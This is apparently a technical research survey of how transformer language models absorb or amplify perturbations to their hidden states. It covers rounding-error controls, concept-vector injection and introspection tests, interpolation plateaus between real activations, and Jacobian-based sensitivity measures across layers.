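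The surviving noise then passes through many more roundings. Suppose two runs differ in one entry by a tenth of a gap. Nine times out of ten, both values round to the same number and the difference disappears. Otherwise, the difference grows tenfold to a whole gap. The average size of the difference stays the same, but its average square is ten times as large, and a vector's length depends on the squares of its entries. Rounding therefore makes a very small difference longer even when the network's own computation leaves it unchanged.

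By a rough estimate, rounding a vector with normally distributed entries to FP16 moves it by about 0.02% of its length, twice the size of the smaller injection (0.01%). Once the two runs round differently, each addition to the stream contributes a new difference of up to about 0.03%. With two additions per layer, the relative drift could reach 0.23% after 31 layers, or about 0.14% if the stream grows 4.5% per layer. This estimate leaves out errors inside the matrix multiplications. *The Illusion of Equivalence* (Chodavarapu and Xu, 2026) measured an average FP16 error of about 0.036% for dot products in LLaMA-2-7B and two other models, which is also larger than the smaller injection.

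Even without an injection, rounding can produce a difference that looks like a growing perturbation. *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant* (2026) compares two runs of TinyLlama-1.1B on the same input, one in FP16 and one in BF16, a 16-bit format with larger gaps between adjacent numbers. The length of the difference between the runs rose roughly linearly over 22 layers, from 0.002 to 0.92. In *Chaos in reason*, the later difference was proportional to the size of the injection only down to a floor of about 0.0005, which matches the gap between adjacent FP16 numbers from 0.5 to 1. Below that floor, shrinking the injection no longer reduced the later difference.

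Islam, Villarreal and colleagues (2026), in *Numerical Instability and Chaos*, distinguish three regimes in Llama-3.1-8B. The tiniest changes to the input usually round away. Slightly larger ones set off rounding differences that spread through the layers, and the size of the change determines the response only above that range. They used 32-bit numbers, so their thresholds are far below those for FP16. At a size of 0.1, a perturbation grew more along the directions to which the model's Jacobian is most sensitive. At 10⁻¹⁰, sensitive, insensitive and random directions gave similar growth curves. This suggests checking whether growth in any injection experiment depends on the perturbation's direction, because growth that does not may be rounding error. *Language models recognize dropout and Gaussian noise applied to their activations* (2026) likewise reports that noise below a minimum strength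 did not affect the models, although an insensitive output could also explain that.

It is less certain how fast rounding errors typically build up. *Numerical Error Analysis of Large Language Models* (Budzinskiy, Fang and colleagues, 2025) proves an upper bound that grows exponentially with depth. In the paper's 5,000 simulations of 40-layer, 20-dimensional transformers with random weights, the mean relative error grew almost exponentially, but the median was orders of magnitude lower, so a few runs with large errors dominated the mean. Anyone averaging drift over texts should therefore check the median too. *TTrace* (2025) found that errors in a 128-layer BF16 model stayed around machine precision, the relative size of a single rounding, and so built up far more slowly than the bound allows. But even a single rounding in FP16 can cause a relative error larger than 0.0001, so the results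 from the smaller injection remain in doubt.

Jing and colleagues argue that numerical artefacts are ruled out because the change from growth to absorption is continuous as the noise gets larger, but a fixed amount of rounding error also produces a continuous change. In the table below, the layers halve the relative drift from the injected noise, whatever its size. Rounding adds an unrelated drift of 0.1% by the last layer, and the total drift is the square root of the sum of the two squared.

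| Injected relative size | Relative drift at the last layer | Drift ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.51% | 0.51 |
| 0.3% | 0.18% | 0.60 |
| 0.1% | 0.11% | 1.12 |
| 0.03% | 0.10% | 3.4 |
| 0.01% | 0.10% | 10 |

The ratio changes smoothly from absorption to strong amplification, even though the network responds to every injection size the same way. Rounding adds a little error at each layer, so drift from the smallest injection would also rise steadily with depth from any starting layer. Jing and colleagues observed this steady rise, so rounding is a serious possible explanation, though not a proven one.

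Repeating the small injection with 32-bit numbers would show whether rounding causes the growth, since the gaps between representable values are about 8,000 times smaller than in FP16. Chodavarapu and Xu used this control when comparing two mathematically equivalent ways of generating text that add numbers in different orders. About 1% of the chosen tokens differed in FP16 but none did in 32-bit arithmetic, and the divergence between the output probabilities fell by a factor of about four million. If the growth from small injections in LLaMA-2-7B also disappeared, absorption would no longer depend on the size of the injection, and the best argument against dilution would be gone. The uneven ratios between neighbouring layers would then be the main remaining sign that some layers do more than pass the noise along.

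### Concept vectors in Llama 3.1 8B

Hahami and colleagues injected meaningful vectors instead of noise to test whether Llama 3.1 8B, a 32-layer chat model, can report changes to its own hidden states. To get a vector for "betrayal", for example, they averaged the model's hidden states over 20 sentences about betrayal and subtracted the average over 20 contrasting sentences. They scaled the result to length one, multiplied it by a strength α, and added it to the tokens of one sentence in a list. The model then had to identify the altered sentence.

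To track the injected vector through the model, Hahami and colleagues recorded three numbers at each layer: the cosine between the perturbed and clean states, the ratio of their lengths, and the projection of their difference on the injected direction v, which measures how much of the difference still points along v. Over the following layers, the cosine returned towards one and the projection decayed roughly exponentially. They interpret this as the residual stream actively recovering from the injection.

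The projection is better evidence than the cosine, which would also rise under dilution. The projection isn't divided by the length of the state, so growth of the stream cannot shrink it. Suppose the injected vector has length 10 and the projection at the same tokens later falls to 2. The stream is a running sum that still contains the vector, so later blocks must have added −8 along v, cancelling most of the injection in at least this direction.

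The whole difference could still be as large as before, though. If the blocks also wrote a vector of length 9.8 perpendicular to v, the difference would still have a length of about 10, because 2² + 9.8² is about 100, but it would have rotated into other directions. A block could cause this through normal processing, by reading a concept, writing something that follows from it and clearing the original. This processing doesn't happen in the clean run, so the perturbed run would not have returned to the clean run's course.

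Yang and Song (2026), in *Before Attention Sinks Form*, observed such a rotation. They altered the singular values of the matrix containing all tokens' hidden states in a Qwen2.5 model. The difference largely kept its length in later layers, but much of the component they had targeted disappeared, and the rest of the difference turned sharply. Tracking only the targeted component would have underestimated how much of the perturbation remained. In GPT-OSS, an open model from OpenAI, most of the targeted component survived while the rest of the difference turned. Yang and Song intervened before the model had formed an attention sink (a token, usually the first, that draws much of the attention). Sinks tend to form early in the stack, so the result shows that rotation can look like damping, but not how often this happens in late layers.

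The measurements of Hahami and colleagues are enough to tell removal from rotation. If q is the ratio of the two lengths and c is the cosine, the relative drift is

√(1 + q² − 2qc).

Multiplying this by the length of the clean state gives the absolute difference. If that difference falls along with the projection, the layers are removing the perturbation. If it stays level while the projection falls, they are replacing the perturbation with something else.

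### Late injections that have no effect

The model correctly identified the altered sentence in up to 88% of trials when the injection was at layer 2, compared with 10% for guessing. For injections at layer 11 or later, accuracy was at or below chance. Hahami and colleagues attribute this to late injections leaving too few layers to work out the answer, and to the stream recovering before the injection can affect the output.

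The experiments support the first reason better. To answer, the model needs attention to carry information from the altered sentence to the last token, and later blocks to turn it into a sentence number. In a simpler version with five sentences and an injection at layer 2, every attention head in layer 3 increased its attention most to the altered sentence. Hahami and colleagues also applied the model's final readout to the states of intermediate layers. Its accuracy rose from 28% at layer 4 to 60% at layer 12 and 72% at layer 20. An injection at layer 20 comes after nearly all of this processing, so the model could answer incorrectly even if every later layer preserved the injection perfectly.

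Recovery is a weaker explanation because an early injection undergoes more of it. Hahami and colleagues place the recovery between layers 2 and 30. A vector injected at layer 2 passes through that whole range and still affects the answer, while one injected at layer 20 passes through only the last part. For recovery to explain the failure, late layers would have to remove the vector much faster than earlier ones, or remove it before attention could pass it on. The fixed injection strengths also complicate the comparison, since the state is longer at layer 20 and a vector of length 5 makes up a smaller share of it.

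In a follow-up experiment, Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026), in *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, removed the problem of fixed strengths by scaling the injected vector to the typical length of the state at each layer. OLMo 3 32B, a 64-layer model, had to choose among nine sentences. When they injected a vector four times the typical length, it answered correctly 89.6% of the time at layer 0 but only 37.7% at layer 6. Starting depth therefore matters even when relative size is equal. Layer 6 is very early in this model, so a lack of remaining layers is a poor explanation for this drop. The first few layers may do something with the signal that later ones do not repeat.

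Two changes to the design would separate the effect of damping from the effect of injecting late. One is to follow the absolute difference at the injected tokens after a late injection. If it reaches the last layer at full length and the answer is still wrong, damping is not the cause. The other is to inject at the last token, where the model produces its answer, and measure the effect on the next-token scores. The signal would then not have to travel between tokens, so a weak effect would be harder to attribute to having too few layers left, although the readout could still be insensitive to that direction.

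Rubin and colleagues also tested whether the injection has a lasting effect. They trained a linear classifier to identify the altered sentence from the last token's hidden state at layer 24. After an injection at layer 0, the classifier was right 99.1% of the time. In a network with random weights, it was still right 37.2% of the time, compared with 11.1% for guessing. A classifier can detect even a small difference, so its accuracy does not measure how large the difference is. Because the experimenters never altered the last token, attention must have copied some effect of the injection there. The stream at the altered sentence could therefore return completely to its unperturbed values while the injection continued to affect the model from another position.

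## Interpolating between real activations

Random noise moves a hidden state to a value that ordinary text would probably never produce. Interpolation experiments instead move the state gradually from its value on one text to its value on another, and track how the later layers respond. The later states often stay close to their values on the first text, then jump to their values on the second. This pattern is a main reason researchers speak of basins and stable regions inside transformers.

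### How the method works

Take two prompts that differ only in their last token, such as "The house at the end of the street was very" and the same words ending in "in". Each token's vector depends only on that token and the ones before it, so the two runs agree everywhere except at the last position. Call the residual stream there, after an early layer, A in the first run and B in the second. The experimenter patches the mixed state A + α(B − A) into the first run in place of A and lets the remaining layers continue. Repeating this for values of α from 0 to 1 gives a series of later states x. If A′ and B′ are the later states at the two ends, the relative distance of x is

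‖x − A′‖ / (‖x − A′‖ + ‖x − B′‖).

The relative distance is 0 at A′ and 1 at B′. If the later layers respond linearly, a state that starts 30% of the way along ends 30% of the way along, and the plot against α is a straight line. In a plateau curve, it stays near 0 at first, climbs steeply over a short stretch, and then stays near 1.

Dilution cannot bend this curve, because the formula does not include the length of the clean state. A plateau therefore requires a nonlinear response, whereas relative drift can fall without one.

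But a plateau doesn't require absolute differences to shrink. Suppose A and B are 10 units apart and a mixed state lies 1 unit from A. If A′ and B′ are 100 units apart and x lies 2 units from A′, the relative distance has dropped from 10% to 2% while the absolute difference has doubled. The curve also has to get from 0 to 1, so its average slope is always one, and if it is flatter than a straight line in one place, it must be steeper in another.

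Straight-line interpolation can also produce a mild plateau that doesn't come from the model's weights. When two states are perpendicular and equal in length, their midpoint is only 71% as long as either, and equal steps of α turn the interpolated state twice as fast there as at the ends. The blocks normalise their input, so they receive only its direction. To avoid this effect, some experimenters rotate the state from A towards B and control its length separately.

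### Plateaus in GPT-2 small

In *Activation plateaus & sensitive directions in GPT2*, Stefan Heimersheim and Jake Mendel (2024) changed the last token's state after the first layer of the 12-layer GPT-2 and recorded the KL divergence, a measure of how far the next-token probabilities had moved. The KL divergence barely changed for the first 40 degrees when they rotated a real state in a random direction, but it rose immediately when they started from an artificial state drawn at random with the same mean and covariance as real ones.

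Heimersheim and Mendel had expected this from a theory about superposition, in which networks store more features than they have dimensions. The features' directions must then overlap, so each active feature slightly activates others. To stop this interference from building up through the layers, a network would need some form of error correction, such as thresholds that discard weak activations. A random perturbation spreads thinly over thousands of features and stays below the thresholds. A perturbation towards another real state is concentrated in perhaps a few hundred features, so it should cross a threshold sooner, and they found that it did.

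This second finding has not held up well. The direction from A to B is B − A, so moving along it removes what is particular to A as well as adding something new. *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2* (Lee and Heimersheim, 2024) instead used the difference between two unrelated states, which leaves A out. Over about two million tokens, real differences and artificial ones with matching covariance then had almost the same effect on the output. Heimersheim has since added a note to the original post expressing less confidence in the result about directions, which is separate from the finding about real and artificial starting points.

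KL divergence also exaggerates how flat a plateau is. In *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2*, Giglemiani, Petrova and colleagues (2024) perturbed the state linearly just before the final readout, where no layers remain to correct the perturbation, and the KL curve still looked like a step. KL divergence is zero when nothing has changed and can never be negative, so it starts with a slope of zero and at first grows with the square of the change.

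Giglemiani and colleagues moved the state toward another real state in steps of 0.5, about 0.9% of its typical length of 56. The curve of plain distance after the last layer began as a sloping straight line. Its slope stayed within 10% of its initial value until step 24 on average, when the perturbation was about 22% of the state's length. The curve was steepest around step 41, or 37%. A plateau in this model is thus a range over which the later state moves slowly and steadily, followed by a range over which it moves fast.

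### Building artificial states from features

If error correction protects any sparse combination of features, an artificial state built from such a combination should also have a plateau. Giglemiani and colleagues tested this with a sparse autoencoder, a small network that rewrites a hidden state as a weighted sum of a few directions, called latents, from a large dictionary. Real states had about 21 active latents on average, and the strongest made up nearly half of the total.

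One method of making synthetic states replaced each latent in a real state with another that occurs about as often. A second method also preserved the angles between the strongest latent and the others. As endpoints for interpolation, states from the second method behaved almost like real ones. The steepest change came at step 43 for these states and step 41 for real states, compared with step 50 for the first method and step 52 for random states.

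The constructed states did worse as starting points. Giglemiani and colleagues moved each kind of state towards a random one and counted the steps until the final distance passed 20. Real states took the most steps. The carefully constructed states did no better than random ones, and those made with the simple recipe gave the steepest curves. The autoencoder's reconstructions of real states did have plateaus, so the autoencoder itself was not the problem.

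So it matters which latents occur together and how strongly, not just whether each one is a plausible direction. This is hard to reconcile with the simplest version of the threshold theory, which predicts a plateau around any sparse mixture. It would be easier to reconcile if the latents only roughly approximate the features the model uses.

### Stable regions sharpen with training

Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024), in *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*, repeated the interpolation in OLMo and Qwen2 models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. They replaced the last token's state after the first layer and measured the distance after the last layer, before the readout. In Qwen2-0.5B, the pair of prompts ending in "very" and "in" gave a clear plateau curve. When the two endings meant nearly the same thing, as in a cloud of "mist" or "dust", the curve was close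 to straight. They infer that similar prompts share a stable region, while prompts that are likely to have different continuations occupy different regions. The contrast was weaker in larger Qwen2 models, perhaps because they distinguish more finely between similar prompts.

The next experiment used 1,000 pairs of unrelated ten-token passages from English books. The far endpoint is a hybrid that places the last token of one passage in the context of another, so no text produces that state. The median curve was nearly straight in models with random weights and grew steeper during training. Larger models had steeper curves, and OLMo-1B's curve stopped getting steeper earlier in training than OLMo-7B's.

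The straight curves at initialisation are the most useful part of this result because they show that the plateaus come from training. A random-weight model has the same normalisation, softmax and residual stream as a trained one, so the architecture alone does not produce the plateaus. The pattern also appeared in GPT, Pythia, Phi and Llama models, but not in Gemma.

A steeper median could mean that more pairs now cross a boundary, or that each boundary is sharper. To check, Janiak and colleagues mapped the output across a flat slice of OLMo-7B's state space that contains three real states. Early in training, the output changed smoothly across the slice. Later, the slice divided into patches of nearly constant output, and the borders between them narrowed, so sharper boundaries explain at least part of the steeper median.

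### Where in the stack plateaus form

Interpolations in GPT-2 Large, which has 36 layers, show how a plateau develops with depth. Recorded a few layers after the substitution, the curve is only slightly bent. Each further layer flattens the ends and steepens the middle. Starting the interpolation later leaves fewer layers and gives a gentler curve. (Depth may therefore explain some of the effect of model size, since OLMo-7B has 32 layers and OLMo-1B has 16.)

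To find which blocks cause the plateaus, the experimenters froze block outputs, setting each to its average over all the interpolation steps. Freezing the MLP blocks removed the plateaus entirely, while freezing the attention blocks changed the curves little. Attention has a smaller role than usual in this experiment because the change is made at the last token and cannot spread to other positions.

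Plateaus also survived in a version of GPT-2 Large that was trained further after its LayerNorm, a close relative of RMSNorm, was replaced with a linear operation. Jing and colleagues propose that normalisation, softmax and the MLP activation functions absorb noise, but the first two do not seem necessary for plateaus. The activation functions fit the evidence better, because at the boundary between two plateaus the MLP blocks became much more sensitive to their input, and more of their neurons switched on or off for a given amount of movement.

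The experimenters also kept the number of layers between substitution and recording constant and moved both points up the stack. Plateaus still formed late in the model, but the early layers sharpened them more than the late layers did. This counts against a special late-layer mechanism, which would leave the curve fairly straight through the lower layers and bend it in the last third. A given number of late layers would then bend the curve more than the same number of early ones. Instead, every layer sharpens the plateaus, and the late layers do so less. Plateaus look strongest at the top of the network because a state measured there has passed through all the layers, so it is easy to attribute the whole effect to the last ones. The evidence covers one model and a few pairs of prompts, so the layers' relative contributions could differ in other models.

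*Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins* (Finlayson, Pernice and colleagues, 2026) uses a different kind of measurement that points the same way. It compared real states with artificial ones that had the same mean and covariance, and tracked how much each layer lengthened them. Real states grew modestly, while artificial ones often shrank, which requires updates that point against the state. In Llama 3.1 8B, which has 32 layers, a cutoff on growth separated the two kinds with a score of 0.98 at layers 18 and 21 (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect). The score fell to 0.76 at layer 28 and 0.56 at layer 31. In the 36-layer Qwen 3 8B, it peaked at 0.97 at layer 26 and fell to chance at the last layer. The layers that treat artificial states most differently from real ones are in the middle of Llama and near the start of the last third of Qwen.

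As artificial states passed through more layers, their growth approached that of real states. Finlayson and colleagues interpret this as error correction. Another possible explanation is that, after several layers, much of the state consists of what those layers have just written, so it may look like a real state without having moved back towards anything. An artificial state has no clean run to return to, so we can't tell from this measurement which explanation is right.

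### Does the model protect some directions?

The superposition theory predicts, more specifically, that a model will respond to a perturbation along one feature but suppress one of the same size divided among several. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, tested this mainly in Gemma-2-9B, although Gemma was the exception in the earlier work on stable regions. They rotated the last token's state at layer 2, keeping its length fixed, and measured the distance from the clean run at the second-to-last layer.

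The plateau-breaking angle is the smallest rotation at which this distance, taken as the median over 30 short texts, exceeds a threshold. For each pair of directions, they set the threshold at half the largest response that both directions could reach on their own. If the two directions break the plateau at angles θ₁ and θ₂, and a mixture of them breaks it at θ, they fit

(sin θ · cos φ / sin θ₁)^p + (sin θ · sin φ / sin θ₂)^p = 1,

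where φ sets the proportions of the mixture. The curve is a superellipse, a family that includes the ellipse at p = 2 and approaches a rectangle as p grows. At p = 2, only the overall size of the push matters, once each direction has been scaled by its own sensitivity. Above 2, a mixture needs a larger push than either pure direction.

The experiment compared three kinds of candidate feature with three controls. Contrastive directions are differences between average states on matched prompts, such as "He ran home" and "She ran home". MELBO searches for directions with a large effect on later layers. The strictest control, random difference, averages differences between unmatched real states.

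| Direction | Mean p (95% interval) | Median p |
|---|---|---|
| Contrastive | 2.42 (2.29–2.62) | 2.30 |
| Autoencoder latents | 2.28 (2.14–2.47) | 2.19 |
| MELBO | 2.21 (2.01–2.42) | 2.16 |
| Random difference | 2.05 (2.00–2.10) | 2.02 |
| Directions of greatest variance (PCA) | 2.03 (1.94–2.12) | 1.97 |
| Random | 2.03 (2.00–2.07) | 2.02 |

The result for contrastive directions held in six models, from the Gemma, Qwen, Llama, Mistral, Aya and Yi families. It also held when the perturbation started at layer 5, 10 or 20 of Gemma-2-9B, and when the measurement was at layer 30 or 35 instead of 40. When Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim gradually rotated the contrastive directions towards random ones, p fell steadily from about 2.4 to 2.0.

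The exponent matters to the theory because at p = 2 the response is a quadratic form, which has no more independent directions than the residual stream has dimensions. It therefore cannot single out the larger number of features that superposition requires. A higher exponent removes this limit.

The measured effect is small, however. For two equally sensitive directions, the formula requires an even mixture to raise the sine of the angle by a factor of 2^(1/2 − 1/p). This is an increase of 5% at p = 2.3 and 12% at p = 3, compared with 41% if each direction had a completely separate threshold. The true effect may be larger, because the candidate directions are imperfect. In a toy network with known features, p was 3 to 3.4 along the true directions and 2.3 to 2.6 along directions with a cosine similarity of about 0.8 to them.

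These results suggest that the model's response favours certain directions, as error correction would require. They don't show that the model corrects errors, and Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim suggest other explanations, including a general robustness learned in training. A high exponent p is also not enough to identify a feature. In preliminary searches for the directions with the highest p, they found some that did not otherwise behave like features. Because p describes where a plateau ends, it doesn't measure whether differences inside the plateau shrink.

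### Converging inside a region and separating at its edge

Finlayson and colleagues examined the boundaries more closely by moving states around a circle centred on the origin, which kept their length constant. They measured the speed of the output, meaning how far it moves for a small turn of the input. The speed was low near a real state and peaked about 90 degrees away on either side. On a circle through two real states, each sat in its own low-speed basin, with a barrier of high speed between them. Pairs of artificial states usually shared one basin. Barrier height separated real pairs from artificial ones with scores of 0.94 to 0.996 in Llama, OLMo and Qwen models. Over a single layer, speed did not distinguish real states from artificial ones, which agrees with the gradual build-up in GPT-2 Large.

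A basin here is a region that expands less than its surroundings, though it may still expand. Rotating the input state by one radian moves it a distance equal to its norm. Dividing the output speed by that norm would show whether nearby states end up closer together than they started or only separate more slowly than states elsewhere.

The basins help predict behaviour. Finlayson and colleagues steered Llama 3.1 8B from English to Chinese by adding a vector at layer 16, choosing its strength for each token so that the state landed at the lowest-speed point of the neighbouring basin. On web text, the model's top choice was a Chinese token 77.9% of the time, compared with 74.8% for the best fixed strength. The gain is modest, but it supports the idea that a steering vector can fail by overshooting a basin as well as by falling short.

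A simple rule shows what such boundaries do to the notion of a contraction rate. Let s be a state's relative distance, and suppose every layer changes it to

s − 0.2 · s(1 − s)(1 − 2s).

The rule leaves both endpoints and the midpoint where they are, and moves everything else towards the nearer endpoint.

| Starting position | After 5 layers | After 10 layers |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.04 | 0.02 |
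| 0.30 | 0.21 | 0.12 |
| 0.45 | 0.42 | 0.37 |
| 0.55 | 0.58 | 0.63 |

The state that starts at 0.10 loses most of its distance from the first endpoint. The states at 0.45 and 0.55 also start 0.10 apart, but they end two and a half times as far apart. Very close to an endpoint, each layer multiplies a small difference by 0.8, a growth rate of −0.22 per layer. At the midpoint, each layer multiplies it by 1.1, a rate of about +0.10. The layers are the same in both cases, so no single rate describes them. An average over many texts would depend on how often the states lie near a boundary, and it could be close to zero in a system that contracts strongly in some places and expands in others.

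### Plateaus and the noise results

The account of plateaus and the account of absorbed noise sound alike but predict opposite trends with size. On a plateau, the model tolerates small changes and gives way to large ones. Jing and colleagues found that relative drift grows after very small changes and falls after larger ones. The table sets their injections beside those in GPT-2 small, with all sizes relative to the length of the clean state. (A rotation of 40 degrees moves a state by 68% of its length.)

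| Experiment | Size | Direction | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jing and colleagues | 0.01% | Random noise on every token | Relative drift grows from every layer shown |
| Jing and colleagues | 1% | Random noise on every token | Usually grows from early layers and fades from middle and late ones |
| Giglemiani and colleagues | 0.9% to about 22% | Towards a real state, last token only | Final distance roughly proportional to size |
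| Giglemiani and colleagues | About 37% | Towards a real state, last token only | Final distance rises fastest |
| Heimersheim and Mendel | Up to 68% | Towards a random state, last token only | KL divergence barely changes |

The smallest step in the GPT-2 work is about as large as the larger noise injection, so the plateau experiments did not test the range where the noise grew. If the curve is smooth near a real state, a change of 0.01% should behave like one of 1%. If the curve is jagged on a very fine scale, it could be steep at almost every point and still change little over a 1% step. Islam and colleagues describe similar behavior in early layers, where minor changes either grow rapidly or vanish completely, but they attribute it to rounding. Rounding may also explain the growth after the smallest noise injections.

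A second puzzle is that noise injected at early layers usually grows, while interpolation from those layers gives the sharpest plateaus. This may be because relative drift is measured against the state's length, and interpolation against the distance between the endpoints. For example, a perturbation might start at 1% of the state's length, with the endpoints 70% of that length apart. If the perturbation grows to 1.5% of the state's length by the last layer and the gap between the endpoints grows to 140%, relative drift has risen by half, but the perturbed state has gone from 1.4% to 1.1% of the way towards the other endpoint.

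The effect of a perturbation also depends on its direction. Noise that is equally likely to point in any direction is an unusually mild test. In GPT-2 small, Lee and Heimersheim found that it changed the output much less than perturbations in random directions drawn with the covariance of real activations. A model that is robust to such noise might not be robust to an equally large perturbation along directions in which real activations vary.

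One experiment could settle most of this. It would run LLaMA-2-7B in 32-bit arithmetic and perturb a single token's state at layers 1, 12 and 24, with perturbations ranging from 0.001% of the state's length to the full distance to another real state. At each size, it would compare plain random noise, differences between unrelated real states, and the direction towards that other state, and record the absolute difference, relative drift and relative distance at every later layer.

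If rounding caused the growth, the absolute difference at each later layer would be proportional to the size of the injected perturbation, from the smallest up to the edge of the plateau. If the small perturbations still grew and the 1% ones still faded, the reversal would be real, and the plateau would have fine structure that coarse interpolation has missed. The absolute difference would also show whether states inside a plateau move closer together or the distance between plateaus only grows faster.

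## Jacobians and Lyapunov exponents across depth

Interpolation shows where later states jump, but not whether nearby states on a plateau draw closer together. Derivatives can answer this for very small differences. A layer's Jacobian describes how the layer changes a small perturbation in any direction, and the product of successive Jacobians does the same for a stack of layers. This description holds only close to the clean run. The Jacobian is also an enormous matrix, and some apparent disagreements about late layers arise because researchers summarize it with different numbers.

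### From one layer to a stack

So far, J has stood for the Jacobian of the layer update alone. The Jacobian of the whole layer, including the skip connection, is M = I + J. A small difference d that enters layer k leaves layer m as Pd, where

P = M(m) · … · M(k+1) · M(k).

The largest singular value of P, written σ_max(P), is the factor by which the stack lengthens a difference in the most sensitive direction. The finite-time maximum exponent over n layers is therefore

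(1/n) · ln σ_max(P).

For a text of 1,000 tokens in a model with 4,096 entries per token, P has about 17 trillion entries, too many to write out in practice. Power iteration finds the largest singular value of P without constructing the full matrix.

1. Start with a random direction v of length one.
2. Push v forward through the layers to get Pv. Automatic differentiation software can do this without building P.
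3. Pull the result back through the same layers to get PᵀPv.
4. Rescale this vector to length one, use it as the new v, and repeat.

Each round multiplies the part of v along each principal input direction by the square of that direction's singular value, so the most stretched direction comes to dominate. The length of Pv then estimates the largest singular value. Stopping early can only underestimate it, and the error shrinks slowly if the two largest singular values are close.

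### Why eigenvalues can hide growth

Both eigenvalues of the matrix [[0.9, 5], [0, 0.9]] are 0.9, and it shrinks vectors along (1, 0) by 10% each time it is applied. But it maps (0, 1) to (5, 0.9), which is about 5.1 times as long, and the largest stretch in any direction is a factor of about 5.2. Power iteration from (1, 0) estimates this factor as 0.9 at first and 5.157 after one round, which is correct to three decimal places. The example is an extreme case of a non-normal matrix, one whose eigenvectors are not perpendicular, because all of its eigenvectors lie along a single line.

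The eigenvalues do determine the long-run behavior. If the same matrix acts repeatedly on (0, 1), the vector eventually shrinks toward zero, but first it grows to 19 times its original length. After 32 steps, the number of layers in Llama 3.1 8B, it is still 6.1 times its original length, and it falls below that original length only at step 55. Such a difference could therefore still be large at the last layer of a transformer of ordinary depth.

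Eigenvalues are even less informative when each layer has its own weights. If one layer applies this matrix and the next applies its transpose, both layers have eigenvalues of 0.9, but their product has an eigenvalue of 26.6. Singular values still give an upper bound, because a stack cannot stretch a vector by more than the product of its layers' largest singular values.

### Worst-case, average and actual stretch

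Even the largest singular value describes only one direction. For example, a layer with 1,000 dimensions might stretch one direction tenfold and shrink the other 999 by 10%. The table shows how such a layer changes three perturbations.

| Perturbation | Cosine with the stretched direction | Change in length |
|---|---|---|
| Worst case | 1 | 10 times |
| Random noise | about 0.03 | 0.95 times |
| Difference between two real states (assumed overlap) | 0.1 | 1.34 times |

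The typical stretch of random noise is the root mean square of all the singular values. The stretch of a pruning error, a steering vector or a difference between two texts depends on the perturbation's direction, so it has to be measured. Two papers that measure different perturbations could therefore both be right, even if one reports that a layer expands strongly and the other that the same layer contracts mildly.

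The worst-case exponent is also biased, because a pre-norm block always passes on a perturbation in the direction of the state unchanged. The exponent therefore cannot be negative, however strongly the block contracts perturbations in other directions.

### Training makes single layers more sensitive

Farid tracked worst-case stretching during the training of two small EleutherAI models, the six-layer Pythia-70M and the twelve-layer Pythia-160M. One measure takes the logarithm of each layer's largest singular value and subtracts the logarithm of the growth in the state's length. A positive result means that the most sensitive direction grows faster than the state. Another measure, coherence, divides the logarithm of the whole stack's largest stretch by the sum of the corresponding logarithms for its layers. It equals one if each layer passes its most stretched direction into the direction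 that the next layer stretches most.

| Measure | Pythia-70M, untrained to trained | Pythia-160M, untrained to trained |
|---|---|---|
| Mean exponent of single layers, relative to state growth | 0.75 to 2.32 | 0.59 to 2.17 |
| Exponent of the whole stack, per layer | 0.87 to about 1.1 | 0.45 to 0.58 |
| Coherence | 0.67 to 0.36 | 0.52 to 0.22 |

In a typical layer of Pythia-70M, a perturbation in the most sensitive direction grows about twice as much as the state before training and about ten times as much after. The sensitivity of the whole stack changes far less, because the directions that consecutive layers stretch line up less well after training. The whole-stack Lyapunov exponent settles by step 4,000 of 143,000, while individual layers are still becoming more sensitive at the last checkpoint.

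Even a small change in rate compounds over depth, so going from 0.87 to 1.1 raises the total worst-case stretch over six layers from about 185 to about 735. These totals don't account for growth of the state itself. Combining the three measures, I estimate that the state becomes roughly a hundred times longer over the same six layers of the trained model, so even a perturbation in the worst direction grows about tenfold or less relative to the state.

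Farid pools all 16 tokens when measuring length, so a massive activation at one of them could account for much of that growth.

The differences by depth are less clear. Before training, the exponent falls from 1.20 in the first layer of Pythia-70M to 0.53 in the last, as the theory of a growing residual stream predicts. At step 128 the last layer drops to 0.22, the closest Farid's reported figures come to contraction in the late layers, and after that every layer becomes more expansive. Garcia (2026) also describes the deep layers of the larger Pythia-410M as expansive in *No Free Swap*.

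None of this rules out late contraction of ordinary perturbations, because a worst-case measure would not detect it. The evidence is also thin, since it comes from two small models and eight prompts of 16 tokens each, with ten rounds of power iteration per estimate. In a six-layer model, the last third is only two layers.

### Layers can resemble each other without compounding

Aubry, Meng and colleagues (2024) found in *Transformer Block Coupling and Its Correlation with Generalization in LLMs* that training brings the layers' directions into agreement, which seems to contradict Farid. They computed the Jacobian of each layer's update, without the identity term, and tested whether one layer's top singular directions also fit another layer's Jacobian. The directions largely fit in trained models, more so in Pythia 6.9B and 12B than in Pythia 1B, but not in untrained models. Across the base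 models tested, the strength of this coupling accounted for 72% of the variation in benchmark scores.

The two results concern different pairs of directions. Coupling compares one layer's input directions with another's input directions, and output directions with output directions. Stretches multiply only if the output directions of one layer match the input directions of the next.

Suppose every layer adds five times the first coordinate of the state to the second. The layers are identical, so they are perfectly coupled, and each can stretch a perturbation 5.2 times. Twelve layers together can stretch it only about 60 times, because each adds the same amount again. Multiplying the twelve individual stretches would give about 380 million. The coherence of this toy stack is 0.21, close to the 0.22 of trained Pythia-160M, although that doesn't mean Pythia works this way.

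Aubry and colleagues found that the length of token vectors grows roughly exponentially with depth in all the trained models they examined. This extends the pattern in GPT-2 XL, and the dilution that comes with it, to many more models. They explain this growth by assuming that input and output directions match. That assumption looks doubtful for Llama 3.1 8B, where Fernando and Guitchounts found that the overlap between the leading input and output directions of the update stayed below about 0.20 at every layer, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match and 0.016 is chance.

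### Late layers and the identity

That measurement comes from their 2026 study, which computed exact Jacobians for every layer of Llama 3.1 8B, OLMo 3 7B and Gemma 4 E4B on 1,000 Wikipedia passages. When applied to the whole layer, including the identity, the same overlap measures symmetry. A symmetric matrix scores 1 because it only stretches or shrinks a set of perpendicular directions, though it may also reverse some of them.

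| Model | Early layers | Middle layers | Late layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 3 7B, untrained | 0.64 | 0.95 | 0.98 |
| OLMo 3 7B, trained | 0.43 | 0.65 | 0.86 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.07 | 0.30 | 0.56 |
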